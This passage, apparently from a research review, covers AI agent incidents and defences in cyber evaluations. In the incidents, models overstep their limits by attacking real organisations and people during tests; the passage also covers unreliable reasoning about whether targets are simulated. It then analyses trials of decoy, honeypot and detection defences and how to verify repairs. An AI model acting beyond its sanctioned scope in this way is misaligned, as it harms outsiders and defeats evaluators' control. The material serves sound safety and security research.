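Other disclosures soon followed OpenAI's. Anthropic reported three incidents on 30 July and later found a fourth. The company's report, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), covers all four. In each, a Claude model gained unauthorised access to another organisation's real systems during a hacking evaluation. The same outside partner built all of these evaluations. The instructions told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake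 had left it connected.

Gooding (2026) reports in *Anthropic Identifies Biased Reasoning and Recklessness as Drivers of Claude’s PyPI Attack* that Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public repository of Python packages and compromised a security company.

The fourth incident happened in January 2026, but Anthropic didn't find it until August. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, had left out a group of runs that also had internet access. It then searched about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. This search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

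A useful estimate of how often this happens would count only runs in which an agent had both a hacking task and internet access. The figure of four in 481 million also counts many transcripts from work unrelated to hacking, as well as runs in which the agent had no connection and so could not reach a real system.

### Actions against real people in an AISI test

The third case, which includes such a count, comes from AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August 2026. The report describes a comparison of two cyber ranges in which agents had to retrieve a protected piece of data. This time AISI had deliberately allowed internet access so that agents could download tools, as a human attacker would. It had also switched off the models' cyber safeguards and had not told the agents to leave real people alone.

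In 10 of 122 runs, an agent took action against real people or organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) gives the number of runs involving Mythos 5, which completes the breakdown:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
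| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

The most serious actions came mainly from one agent. It tried to add malicious code to a public open-source project and created false identities to persuade a maintainer to accept the code, but the maintainer refused. The activity began on 25 July, and AISI's general security monitoring detected it on 28 July. Staff stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert. AISI has found no resulting harm but says that in several cases only human vigilance prevented harm.

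Some runs had a faulty prompt, which led the agent to believe it could not solve the task without going beyond its scope. This probably made the behaviour more common, as the unsolved tasks seem to have done in OpenAI's test. The faulty prompt can't be the whole explanation, because agents behaved the same way in some runs where they had everything they needed for the intended solution.

Mythos 5 behaved this way in 9 of 43 runs (21%), in a test with faulty prompts and open internet access. Its rate could be much higher or lower under other conditions.

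### Changes to the test environments

AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations after the incident. By 1 October, it had tightened its controls on internet access, begun monitoring runs in real time, and reviewed the design of its tests (AISI, *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026). It could then resume most evaluations. Agents in its cyber tests no longer get internet access by default. The review added checks that each task is correctly specified and that an agent can solve it by the intended route.

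OpenAI quarantined the research model that had driven the attack and delayed some training. It is building more isolated test environments, restricting internet access, and spending more on automated monitoring of agents' reasoning. An internal team had seen agents exchanging messages in late May, but the people who handled a related security incident in early July didn't know about this warning.

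In November, the Australian government published general guidance, *Securing AI testing environments*. It advises testers to limit an agent's permissions, use login credentials they can quickly revoke, and rehearse an emergency shutdown. It also warns against relying only on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards. AISI (2026) also holds that a test environment has to prevent harm even if the model behaves unexpectedly.

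Lin and colleagues had taken similar precautions a year earlier. They gave the agents an explicit list of permitted targets, and an observer could end a session at any time. No agent went outside the permitted network, but the agents ran on much weaker models and made few runs, so this result doesn't show that the precautions would have been enough in 2026.

### What a small test would have missed

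A short series of runs can miss rare behaviour. At Mythos 5's observed rate of 21%, ten independent runs would miss the behaviour about 10% of the time. At a rate of one run in 43, ten runs would miss it 79% of the time, and a tester would need 128 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Most of the studies described earlier used ten runs or fewer per model, so they could easily have missed an unusual route, whether it led outside the test or through an overlooked part of the target.

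The five models with no unsanctioned actions averaged only about nine runs each. A model that takes unsanctioned actions in as many as 30% of runs could plausibly take none in nine, so the table doesn't show that these models were safer than Mythos 5.

All these figures also depend on the assumption that one run cannot affect another, which was false in two of the incidents. OpenAI's agents shared discoveries, and METR found that together they reached milestones none could have reached alone. In AISI's test, one agent left public offers of help and instructions for reusing its accounts, which later agents found and used. Nine runs that influence one another provide less information than nine independent runs. Their success rate also partly reflects the group's work, and an agent working alone might do much worse.

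Once testers know about a rare behaviour, they can recreate the situation and repeat it safely. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) did this with simulated versions of AISI's test. Mythos 5 again attacked people outside its task, and models from other companies gave similar results. In September, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out such attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models.

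Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators count attacks on simulated people as important evidence even when the agent's reasoning describes the situation as a simulation. This seems right, even if one suspects that an agent attacks simulated people only because it can tell they are simulated, since Mythos 5's reasoning was a poor guide to whether people were real. It often reasoned that the people were simulated, but its justifications were invalid, and it had reasoned in the same way in July, when the people were real. The researchers also found that it frequently attacked in situations where, when they asked it directly, it answered that doing so would harm real people.

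### What an offline test leaves out

Testing without internet access protects outsiders, but it also removes routes that a real attacker could use, such as downloading a new tool, looking up a recently published flaw, finding a leaked password or deceiving an employee. An agent that fails in an offline copy of a network might still succeed against the real one through these routes.

Testers can restore some of this by supplying tools and documentation, or by adding simulated employees for an agent to contact. AISI is trying to preserve realism by controlling connections in finer detail instead of cutting them all. But designers have to decide in advance what to include, so the routes they restore are likely to be ones they already had in mind. The AISI and OpenAI agents took routes that their evaluators had not expected.

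The change also makes older and newer results harder to compare. Internet access was standard in AISI's cyber tests until the incident, but the models that attacked Zero Energy in December had none. Differences in results can therefore come from the test conditions as well as the models.

Testing on a live network avoids the problem of missing routes, but other researchers cannot repeat the test. The university had to fix the flaws found in the ARTEMIS study before publication, so a new agent would face a different network. Lin and colleagues plan to build copies for future tests, which would allow many runs from the same starting state. However, Zero Energy's accidental head start shows that a mistake in setting up a copy can affect every run.

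### What real attackers ask for

In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They sorted 13,873 observations of this activity using ATT&CK, MITRE's public catalogue of attack techniques.

The accounts mostly used Claude to prepare attacks: 69% used it to develop attack tools, usually malicious software, and 65% used it to disguise files or code. Only 54 accounts, or 6.5%, used it for lateral movement between machines, which cyber ranges are built to test. The most common techniques changed little over the year, although requests to build tools fell somewhat and requests to find accounts inside a network rose.

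These figures mostly reflect what people asked for, whereas in Lim and colleagues' free-choice runs the agent chose the attack family. The 69% may show that criminals find Claude useful for writing software, but it doesn't show that Claude would take that approach if it were choosing the attack itself. Attackers may also move through networks as often as before, using other tools that Anthropic cannot see.

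The sample is also limited to Claude users whom Anthropic caught and whose activity it could describe in enough detail to classify. It therefore misses attackers who avoided notice or used an open-weight model on their own computers. Guru and colleagues rated 33% of the accounts as medium risk or higher in the first half of the year and 56% in the second. They acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the increase.

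The data also cannot be used to calculate a success rate for any technique. An account counts towards the 69% if it used Claude to develop an attack tool, even if the tool never worked. Calculating a success rate would require the number of attempts against real targets and the result of each, but Anthropic usually sees only the part of an attack that passes through its service.

The best-known case in the data, an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, has the same limitation. People set the direction, and Claude carried out much of the surveying, break-ins and movement between machines. The campaign compromised government and infrastructure targets in several countries. Guru and colleagues gave it their maximum risk score of 100, although it used 30 techniques, about as many as dozens of accounts they rated as medium risk. They attribute the difference to the scaffold,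 which let Claude link the techniques into a continuous attack. A list of techniques doesn't show how they were linked, so two campaigns with identical lists could have followed quite different attack paths.

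## Can tests with a varying attacker show that a defence works?

A controlled trial can show whether a defence lowers an attacker's success rate, unlike records of real campaigns, which rarely include success rates. The tester runs the same agent against the same target with and without the defence, and compares how often it succeeds in each group of runs. The model version, scaffold, instructions, budget and starting state have to match across the groups. Each group needs many runs because the agent's results would vary even if the defence did nothing.

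The timing of the runs can also make a useless defence look effective. In *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?*, Claude's success rate at SQL injection was 30 percentage points lower in the second half of its runs, probably because of the server errors. If Erdem had switched on a useless defence halfway through, the drop would have looked like strong evidence that it worked (p = 0.002, Fisher's exact test). Alternating runs with and without the defence avoids this, because an outage then affects both groups about equally.

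### How many runs a trial needs

Suppose an agent breaks into an undefended network in 8 of 10 runs and into a defended copy in 5 of 10. Fisher's exact test gives about a 35% chance of a gap at least this large, in either direction, if the defence had no effect.

Ten runs per arm are also too few to detect a real effect of this size. If the defence truly cut the success rate from 80% to 50%, such a trial would give a p-value below 0.05 only about 13% of the time. For an 80% chance of detecting a fall from $p_1$ to $p_2$, each arm needs about

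$$n \approx \frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{2\bar{p}(1-\bar{p})} + 0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}\right)^2}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

runs, where $\bar{p}$ is the average of the two rates. For a fall from 80% to 50%, this gives $(1.32 + 0.54)^2 / 0.09$, or about 40 runs per arm. Fisher's test is slightly stricter and needs about 45.

Large effects take far fewer runs to detect, and about ten per arm are enough for a fall from 80% to 10%. But 80 runs in total can be expensive on a realistic network. The median GPT-6.2 Astra run on Zero Energy cost $168, so 80 runs at that price would cost more than $13,000.

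### Do decoys add anything to ordinary hardening?

Several trials published in 2026 tested deception as a defence. A legitimate user has no reason to touch a decoy, so any contact with one is a warning. An attacker who spends time on a decoy also has less time for the real target.

Ghifiardi (2026), in *Optional Traps*, tested whether decoys work when a real weakness is also within reach. The target was a small records service that leaked a genuine access key. In a first experiment, a small language model attacked the service once without decoys and once with each of two kinds of decoy. In both runs with decoys, it ignored them, read the leaked key and exported the records in six requests. In the run without decoys, it also found the key, but it kept using the wrong address for the export until its time ran out.

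The experiment shows only that an agent can bypass decoys when it already has a working route. It is not good evidence that decoys help the attacker. The sessions with decoys used the same random seed and exactly the same number of tokens, so they were probably the same run twice, and the failure without decoys was an ordinary mistake by the agent.

The main experiment had 60 sessions with an even smaller model, 20 in each of three arms. Ghifiardi fixed the plan before the first session, rotated the order of the arms, and used the same random seed for the three sessions in each set:

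| Arm | Records exported | Attacker cut off |
|---|---|---|
| The service leaks the real key | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Hardened: Ghifiardi has removed the leak | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Hardened, with a false key where the leak was | 0 of 20 | 19 of 20 |

Ghifiardi concludes that hardening stopped the attacks from succeeding and that the false key added detection. The evidence that hardening worked is very strong, but unsurprising, because the leak was the only weakness Ghifiardi had planted. The experiment could not have shown any further prevention from the false key, because the success rate was already zero without it.

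The trial would have needed a fourth arm, with the leak still open and decoys added, to test whether decoys prevent attacks. The first experiment had that arrangement but ran only one session of each kind. The owner of a real network has probably not found every weakness, so a decoy might catch an intruder who would otherwise have got in, but the trial didn't test this.

The detection result is more useful. The gateway cut off 19 of 20 attackers (95% interval 76% to 99%), and removing the leak could not have done that. In the remaining session, the agent read the false key but presented a different one that the service did not recognise.

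### A trial without an undefended arm

In *LLM-Based Penetration Testing in the Presence of Honeypots*, Xie, Nagasubramaniam and colleagues (2026) put 8 honeypots (decoy machines) among 12 genuinely vulnerable machines and gave an agent a few dollars' worth of model use to attack them. They compared three ways of choosing targets: picking at random, giving each machine an equal share of the budget, and using a program that estimated which machines were honeypots. They ran each method three times at each of five budgets.

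With $5, the agent took over an average of 2.33 real machines per run when it chose at random, 3.00 with equal shares and 3.66 with the program. The totals over three runs were 7, 9 and 11 machines. That is too little evidence to rank the methods firmly, especially as the agent could break into only four of the real machines.

Every run included honeypots, so the results cannot show how much the honeypots protected the other machines. Xie and colleagues would have needed comparison runs with only the 12 real machines and the same budget to measure that.

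The study shows that a honeypot's value depends on the attacker. An agent that entered one and stayed wasted $0.50 on average, while an agent with a program that signalled when to leave wasted $0.04. The program detected every honeypot the agent had entered, but it relied on a difference between decoys and real machines that the researchers had built into the network, so it might do worse on other networks.

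### Moving the attacker to a copy

*A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* (Roh, Ryu and colleagues, 2026) describes a defence that combines decoys with an isolated second copy of the application, called the shadow. Before an attack, a language model reads the application's source code and plans false pages and credentials. A program called a router watches for signs of an attack. Once it has identified an attacker, it sends all of that attacker's later requests to the shadow.

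They compared this defence with no defence, using one run per task in each arm:

| Attacker and tasks | Real application compromised, no defence | Real application compromised, with defence |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, 40 CVE-Bench tasks | 26 | 5 |
| ARTEX, the same 40 tasks | 20 | 0 |
| ARTEX, 20 new tasks | 15 | 0 |

ARTEX, an attack framework that criminals and spies used in real intrusions in 2026, ran on the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash in this trial. The last row is the fairest test. The first row probably overstates how well the defence works, because Roh and colleagues developed it using that attacker and those tasks.

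One run per task cannot show how reliably the defence protects any particular application. But variation between runs is a poor explanation for the overall result. McNemar's test looks only at tasks on which the two arms gave different results. On the new tasks there were 15, and on all of them ARTEX succeeded only without the defence. If the defence did nothing, each difference would be equally likely to go either way, and all 15 would agree with a probability of

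$$2 \times 0.5^{15} \approx 0.00006$$

Other features of the trial are harder to assess. Nine of ARTEX's 40 defended runs on the first set were invalid or missing, mostly because the agent had used a web tool, although none of the invalid runs compromised the application either. ARTEX kept a database between tasks, and in 147 of 176 recorded runs its tools returned information from other tasks. When Roh and colleagues excluded the tasks for which ARTEX had earlier records of the same flaw, all the differences still favoured the defence, by 13 to 0 and 11 to 0. The defended runs had a 25% longer time limit, but deliberate delays in the decoys' responses used some of the extra time.

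The trial had no arm in which the router simply refused an identified attacker's requests, an approach that might have protected the application just as well. The router's task was also easier than it would be on a public website, because all of the attacker's requests reached it through one channel and it did not have to identify the sender.

Roh and colleagues also tested a more elaborate version, in which a language model added new decoys during the attack. Claude's successes fell from five to one, but that difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.22). ARTEX's successes stayed at zero, so they could not fall any further, the same problem as in Ghifiardi's trial.

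### Decoys that grow during the attack

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AgentSnare*, left the real application open throughout. Their system, AgentSnare, invents a decoy computer as the agent explores it, using a small language model to write new files and records that fit what the agent has already seen. They tested it with 15 CVE-Bench tasks and four attacking models, which makes 60 pairs of model and task. Each defence faced every pair three times, and a pair counted as exploited if any of the three runs succeeded:

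| Defence | Pairs exploited, out of 60 |
|---|---|
| None | 29 |
| 13 fixed decoys and traps | 29 |
| Cowrie, a standard honeypot | 19 |
| HoneyLLMd, a honeypot that adapts its answers | 13 |
| AgentSnare | 0 |

The fixed decoys made no difference to the total, which fits Ghifiardi's observation that an agent can ignore a decoy beside a working route. Six of the 13 decoys didn't match what the agent was looking for at the time, and it gave up on another five after one or two checks. It skipped the other two because it already had better evidence about the real target.

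AgentSnare's result of zero successful attacks is impressive, but only 29 of the 60 pairs test the defence, because the agents failed on the other 31 even without it. The upper limit of the 95% Wilson interval is 12% for zero out of 29, compared with 6% for zero out of 60. Claude Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.3 account for 24 of the 29, so the trial provides much less evidence about GPT-5.4 and MiniMax M3, which exploited only three and two tasks undefended.

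The agents sent half of their tool calls to AgentSnare's decoy, which left about 100 of the 200 calls allowed per run for everything else. Some attacks may have failed because the agent had too few calls left for the real target. Running the agents without the defence and with a limit of 100 calls would test this. If they still exploited close to 29 pairs, the shortage of calls could not explain much of the effect.

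### A fall from 95.8% to 79.2%

In *AgentTrap*, Wang, Yu and Sun (2026) placed a decoy page beside a real page that had an exploitable flaw. The decoy, also called AgentTrap, changes its answers as the agent pursues it and eventually tries to make the agent hand over the key it uses to access its language model. They tested eight agents with two models each and ran each combination three times. The agents' success rate fell from 95.8% to 79.2%.

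With 16 combinations and three runs of each, every arm had 48 runs, so the percentages stand for 46 and 38 successes. If all the runs were independent, Fisher's test would give a p-value of 0.027, which is reasonable evidence that the defence did something. But three runs of the same agent tend to have similar results, and the lost successes were concentrated in a few combinations:

| Agent and model | No defence | AgentTrap |
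|---|---|---|
| CAI with DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| PentestAgent with DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| CAI with DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| PentestGPT with Claude Opus 4.8 | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Strix with DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| The other 11 combinations | 32 of 33 | 32 of 33 |

(This PentestAgent is not the 2025 system of the same name by Shen and colleagues.)

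The first two rows account for five of the eight lost successes. Without those rows, successes fell from 41 of 42 to 38 of 42 with the defence, which could easily be chance (p = 0.36). Counting each combination once is another way to allow for the similarity between runs. With the defence, the attacker succeeded less often in five combinations and more often in none (p = 0.06).

The table also includes drops of one successful run, and results from three runs vary a great deal. PentestGPT with Claude Sonnet 5 succeeded twice without a defence, never against a fixed decoy, three times against a decoy that escalated on a fixed schedule, and twice against AgentTrap. These counts don't show that the fixed decoy was the strongest defence.

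AgentTrap probably protects against some agents, since it also obtained the access keys of CAI and PentestAgent in 9 of their 12 runs. The average fall of 17 percentage points describes the result poorly, because it may not match how any agent behaved. Even taking that average at face value, the attackers still got into the real page nearly four times out of five. Wang and colleagues plan many more runs of each combination.

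### Why did fewer attacks succeed?

A lower success rate can have several causes, with different consequences for the defender. If the defence blocked the attack, more attempts by the same route should fail too. If a decoy diverted the agent, an agent that ignores the decoy could still exploit the weakness. If the budget ran out, an attacker with more money might succeed. If the agent never tried the defended route, the trial did not test the defence.

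| Possible cause | Records that help to identify it |
|---|---|
| The defence blocked the attack | The defence's log of what it refused, together with evidence that the same request works without it |
| A decoy diverted the agent | Traffic to the real target and the decoy, and a check of whether the attack worked on the decoy |
| The budget ran out | The reason each run stopped, and how much of the budget the agent spent on each machine |
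| The agent never tried the route | The target's traffic log, which contains no attempt on that route |
| Something else failed | Error messages from the model's provider, the scaffold and the test network |

Roh and colleagues could separate the first two causes because they checked both copies of the application. In the basic defended arm, ARTEX's attack worked on the shadow in 14 of the 40 original tasks and 12 of the 20 new ones. On these tasks, the defence had diverted a working attack to the shadow. A trial that checked only the real application would have recorded the same zeros and made it look as if ARTEX could no longer carry out the attacks.

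Wang and colleagues collected similar evidence for AgentSnare. They recorded the share of all actions that went to the decoy (50%), the share of actions after first entering the decoy that stayed there (57%), and the share of completion claims that relied on evidence from the decoy (90%). The last figure is strong evidence of diversion, but the measures don't always rise and fall together. GPT-5.4 spent the least time in the decoy but based 97% of its claims on it.

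Ghifiardi also ran teams of agents against the hardened service, and no team exported any records. In one test, all the agents shared one computer, and the attackers ran out of time after about five turns each without triggering the defence. In another, all 90 attempts to export the records went to an address that did not exist, so they would have failed even without the defence. The gateway did cut off three of the five attackers in that test, 39 to 59 seconds after the service offered the false key.

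An agent's habits can make a defence look better or worse than it is. In the example network, protecting A stops an agent that always goes through A but leaves the other route open. Protecting B doesn't change that agent's success rate, however good the protection is. Attack-selection bias makes this a real risk, and more runs of the same agent won't remove it. The tester has to check the traffic log to see whether the agent attacked the part of the network that changed.

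A run can also fail for several reasons. An agent may use most of its budget in a decoy, return to the real target and run out before it finishes. Giving each failed run a single cause would hide this, so testers should record the full sequence of events. Erdem recommends that logs at least separate what the model did from what its provider did.

### Do varied routes defeat detection?

Many detection systems look for known patterns of activity, which an agent that takes a different path each time might avoid. GPT-4o-mini followed 98 different sequences of stages in Erdem's 100 runs. Erdem therefore suggests watching for changes between stages of an attack, especially from surveying a machine to attacking it, instead of matching exact commands.

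The order of stages itself varied across those 98 sequences, but the suggestion can still work because a defender doesn't need to recognise the whole sequence. Every successful attack has to move from looking to attacking, and one reliable alarm at that point would be enough. The alarm would have to be fast, because the four models reached their first successful exploit after an average of four to six steps, or roughly 15 to 30 seconds.

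Erdem did not build or test such an alarm. The stages came from the models' own labels, which a defender would not see, and the scaffold's prompts may have made these models behave more regularly than agents in general. The honeypot also had no ordinary users, so the rate of false alarms during normal work is unknown. If they were constant, the alarm would be of little use even if it caught every attack.

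In *Say Shibboleth*, Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026) found habits that persist even when an agent's path changes. They built decoy services that release something the attacker wants only after it provides certain information, such as the name of its language model and a written reason for a change. They then tried to identify which of 15 models was attacking, across several scaffolds and seven kinds of task.

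On the two services that collected both kinds of information, they named the right model in 90% to 92% of runs. Most of this accuracy came from the agents' own statements, since the first believable name an agent gave was right in 88% to 90% of runs. From writing style alone, they identified the model in 45% of runs on one service and 54% on the other, compared with about 7% for random guessing. A defender who relied on style alone would therefore do much better than chance but still often be wrong.

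In another test, the researchers told six of the models to give a false name. Accuracy from relying on the stated name fell to 8%, while writing style still identified the right model in 77% of runs. The 77% is higher than in the main test, but it may overstate how well the method would work against an unfamiliar attacker, because this test covered fewer attacking models and only one kind of task, and the researchers had writing samples from every scaffold and task in use.

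Pasquini and colleagues identified scaffolds in a different way, from traits such as how long a scaffold waits for a slow answer. They picked the correct scaffold out of four in 92% of runs. These traits come from ordinary software and don't depend on the route the model chooses, which may be why they are so consistent. Claude Opus 5 was the only model they ran in Claude Code, so in that case they couldn't separate the model's effect from the scaffold's.

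Recognising an agent is a different task from detecting an attack. All the clients in these experiments were attackers, and the researchers only had to work out which kind. In Ghifiardi's tests, one legitimate agent already had a valid key, but it found the false one, used it instead, and lost its access. A company whose customers use agents therefore can't assume that everything that touches a decoy is hostile. Roh and colleagues' router never misidentified their harmless visitor, but that visitor was a simple program that followed links.

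Variation makes exact patterns less useful for detecting agents, but detection is still possible. A defender can look for something that every route includes, put a decoy where the agent has to look, or identify the agent by traits that don't depend on its route. The trials directly support only the decoy, and most of that evidence comes from small models.

### Would another agent get through?

AgentTrap's result against one agent can be a poor predictor of its result against another. It stopped CAI with DeepSeek-V4-Flash in all three runs but had no effect on Claude Code in any of six. The reasons it failed also differed. In AIDA, Claude Code and PentestGPT, the model recognised that the decoy was meant to obtain its key and refused to hand it over. Strix could not have handed over its key anyway, because its attack tools had no access to it. Replacing either the model or the scaffold can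 therefore change the result.

AgentSnare worked against all four models in its main trial, which is better evidence that it would work against others. But with only four models, even a random sample with no failures would be compatible with the defence failing against up to 49% of all models. All four also ran in the same scaffold, PentestGPT.

Wang and colleagues then tried Rouxii, an agent that another group had designed to suspect decoys. It exploited 3 of 15 tasks without a defence and none with AgentSnare. This is encouraging but weak evidence, since a useless defence would produce a three-to-zero difference in either direction a quarter of the time. Rouxii also based fewer of its claims to have finished on evidence from the decoy, 78% compared with 97% for an ordinary agent with the same model.

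The older version of PentestGPT completed only about half the intermediate steps on the machines it never took over. Its attacks on those machines would fail with or without a defence, so a trial with it could not show whether the defence would stop an agent that could otherwise take them over. This limitation matters for newer agents because Lovelace and colleagues expect better models and scaffolds to extend attacks further.

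How well a result carries over to other agents should also depend on how the defence works. Removing a leaked key blocks that route for every agent, even one much stronger than Ghifiardi's small model, although a stronger agent may find a different weakness. A decoy works only while the agent believes it or at least keeps spending effort on it. Roh and colleagues' defence depends on the attacker revealing itself early, but once the router has identified the attacker, the agent can't reach the real application, whether or not it believes the decoys. Claude Opus 4.8 never submitted a false secret in 80 defended runs, but it still compromised far fewer applications than it did without the defence.

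None of these trials used GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.2 Astra, the models that got through Zero Energy. To find out whether a decoy would stop them, a defender has to repeat the trial with these models, both with and without the decoy, because the earlier success rate without the defence was also measured with the old agent.

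## After a repair, how can testers tell that a route is closed?

A team that repairs one known attack route often has only a few runs to check the repair. Amitai Ratzon, chief executive of the security-testing company Pentera, describes such a case in Computer Weekly's *Anthropic's Mythos raises the stakes for security validation*. A team used an agent to find a complex attack path, fixed the weaknesses along it, and ran the agent again. The agent took a different path, so the team couldn't tell whether the fixes had closed the first one or the agent just hadn't taken it this time.

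### What a few clean runs show

Suppose an agent completed a route in 30% of its runs before the repair. If the repair did nothing, each new run still has a 70% chance of not using the route, so five runs in a row would miss it $0.7^5 \approx 17\%$ of the time. It takes nine runs to bring that below 5%. In general, if an agent completes an open route with probability $q$ per run, the chance that $n$ runs all miss it is $(1-q)^n$. To keep this chance at or below $\alpha$, a tester needs

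$$n \ge \frac{\ln \alpha}{\ln(1-q)}$$

The answer depends heavily on $q$, which can differ widely even between two steps by the same model. In *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?*, Gemini downloaded files from the file server in 32 of 100 runs but read the login details in only 2. If a repair had been meant to prevent these steps, the retest would have needed very different numbers of runs:

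| Step | Share of runs before a repair | Chance that five runs miss it if nothing changed | Runs needed to get below 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen reads the login details | 60% | 1% | 4 |
| Gemini downloads the files | 32% | 15% | 8 |
| Gemini reads the login details | 2% | 90% | 149 |

Few testers have 100 earlier runs from which to estimate $q$. If the 30% came from three runs out of ten, nine clean runs after the repair are weaker evidence than they seem. Even if the repair had no effect, all three uses of the route in the 19 runs would fall among the first ten about 12% of the time. Testers would need 16 clean runs to bring that probability, the p-value of a one-sided Fisher's exact test, below 5%.

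None of these figures is the probability that the flaw is still there, which also depends on how likely the repair was to fail in the first place. Suppose half of such repairs fail. Of 1,000 repairs, 500 leave the route open, and about 84 of those would still pass five clean runs at $q = 0.3$. All 500 successful repairs would pass too. So 84 of the 584 repairs that pass, or about 14%, have left the flaw in place. With a prior probability $\pi$ that the repair failed, the formula is

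$$P(\text{still open} \mid n \text{ clean runs}) = \frac{\pi(1-q)^n}{\pi(1-q)^n + (1-\pi)}$$

If only one repair in five fails, the same five runs leave a 4% chance that the route is open.

Both formulas assume that runs are independent and that the agent's preferences stay the same. A repair can easily break the second assumption. If the team updates the software on machine A in the example network, the agent may notice the newer version and start with B, even though the update didn't fix the flaw. Then $q$ falls close to zero without any improvement in security, and many more ordinary runs might not reveal the remaining flaw.

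The traffic log gives better evidence because it shows whether the agent attacked the repaired step and failed or never tried it. Suppose the step from A to Target used to succeed in 90% of attempts. If the repair had changed nothing, two attempts in separate runs would both fail only 1% of the time, so two such failures are stronger evidence than five runs in which the agent never tried the step. A tester can get more attempts by starting the agent on A, or by telling it to attack that step and checking that it did.

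### Retesting until the result is clean

The PCI Security Standards Council sets security rules for companies that handle payment cards. Its older guidance, *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS) Requirement 11.3 Penetration Testing*, told testers to repeat a test after each correction "until the test is clean". The current rules also require a repeat test to verify corrections, according to the security company Blaze Infosec.

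Repairing and retesting until a test comes back clean works well if the test always finds an open route. If an agent finds an open route in 30% of runs, a useless repair passes a one-run retest 70% of the time. A team that retests once after each useless repair has a 97% chance of getting a clean result within three tries.

Some commercial agents retest only the original finding. AWS's *Revalidate penetration test findings* describes a feature that logs in to the application and repeats the validation steps for each selected finding, without looking for new flaws. It reports "Active" if the agent reproduced the flaw and "Resolved" if it could not. AWS advises customers to retest after each repair attempt until the result is "Resolved". A focused retest should miss an open flaw much less often than a fresh run, but AWS gives no rate. If it missed 10% of the time, a customer who retested after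 each of three failed repairs would get at least one false "Resolved" in 27% of cases.

### The case for replaying the same steps

Ratzon argues that testers can tell whether a repair worked only by repeating the attack exactly, with the same techniques in the same order and under the same conditions. Noam Hirsch, a product marketing manager at Pentera, makes the same argument in an article for The Hacker News. Hirsch writes that if the method changes between tests, a team can't tell an improvement in security from a change in the test. Pentera sells a product built around a deterministic attack engine, so both Ratzon and Hirsch have a commercial interest in this conclusion. Neither article gives data comparing replay with repeated agent runs.

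The argument is still sound for the exact steps in the recording. If a recorded attack works 98% of the time on the unrepaired system, one failed replay is about as informative as eleven runs in which an agent that normally takes the route 30% of the time does not take it, and the replay costs far less. But a replay can also fail because a password has expired or a machine has a new address, so a failed replay alone does not support Hirsch's stronger claim that the issue was fixed if the exploitable gap is gone when the sequence runs again.

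*The History Is the Detector* (2026) uses a check to confirm that the repair is what stopped the attack. The recorded attack has to work on the original program, fail after the repair, and work again when the researchers undo the repair. If an expired password had stopped the attack, the last attempt would fail too, which would show that the test was faulty. An AI system wrote repairs for 23 flaws, and all 23 passed. The result is preliminary because it relies on the system's own transcript of what happened, and only 11 of the flaws were in an independent project. Undoing a repair on a working network would be reckless, so testers would need to run this check on a copy.

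Hirsch describes Pentera's product as running a fixed attack sequence in which AI adapts individual techniques to what it encounters. This should help when a harmless detail of the network has changed, but it brings back some of the variation that replay is supposed to remove. A tester comparing two such tests would need to know which parts the AI changed.

### The same flaw by another way in

If testers replay an attack after a repair and it fails, they know only that those steps no longer work. *Root-Cause-Driven Automated Vulnerability Repair* (2026) calls such checks "complete but not sound", meaning that correct repairs pass but some faulty ones do too. *PatchIsland* (2026) calls a repair that passes "plausible", since it may only suppress the symptom.

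*P2Patch* (Iranmanesh, Moradi Sabet and colleagues, 2026) measured how often a repair that stops one attack leaves the same flaw open to another, using 101 publicly known flaws in C, C++ and Java programs. For each flaw, one agent wrote a working attack and another repaired the program until that attack failed. The first agent then looked for a different attack on the same flaw in the repaired program. It found one in 41 of the 101 runs, so a team that had only replayed the original attack would have accepted 41 repairs that left the flaw exploitable.

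The agents found 68 such attacks in total, and the success rate did not fall as the repairs accumulated. Of the 99 runs that attacked a repair, 41% found a new attack in the first round. Of the runs that continued, 37% found one in the second round, 53% in the third and 50% in the fourth. Only eight runs reached the fourth round, so the later rates are rough. Four runs were still finding new attacks when they reached the four-round limit.

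The 41% may be somewhat too high as a measure of different attacks, because the software rejected exact repeats but not attacks with only minor differences. The repairs also came from Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, and experienced developers might do better. Still, for 40 of the 101 flaws, Iranmanesh and colleagues found attacks that also got past the developers' official fix. In one widely used Java library, a 2016 fix stopped the reported attack, but a close variant still worked until 2025.

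These results concern single programs. In a network, an attacker can also reach the same goal without touching the repaired flaw. Replaying the short route in the example network does not test the long one. PCI SSC's *Penetration Testing Guidance* (2015) notes that human testers who find a flaw in one part of an application may not find every other instance of it, so the owner should look for the same weakness elsewhere when making repairs.

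### Exploring with agents and checking by replay

Ratzon accepts that replay tests only what the team already knows, and sensibly proposes combining it with agents. The agents look for new attack paths, and a deterministic engine replays what they find so that the team can verify repairs.

If the agents stop once they find the original route, nobody checks the repaired system for variants of it. *P2Patch* avoids this by sending the attacking agent back after each repair. It also keeps every successful attack and replays them all at the end, in case a later repair has reopened an earlier route.

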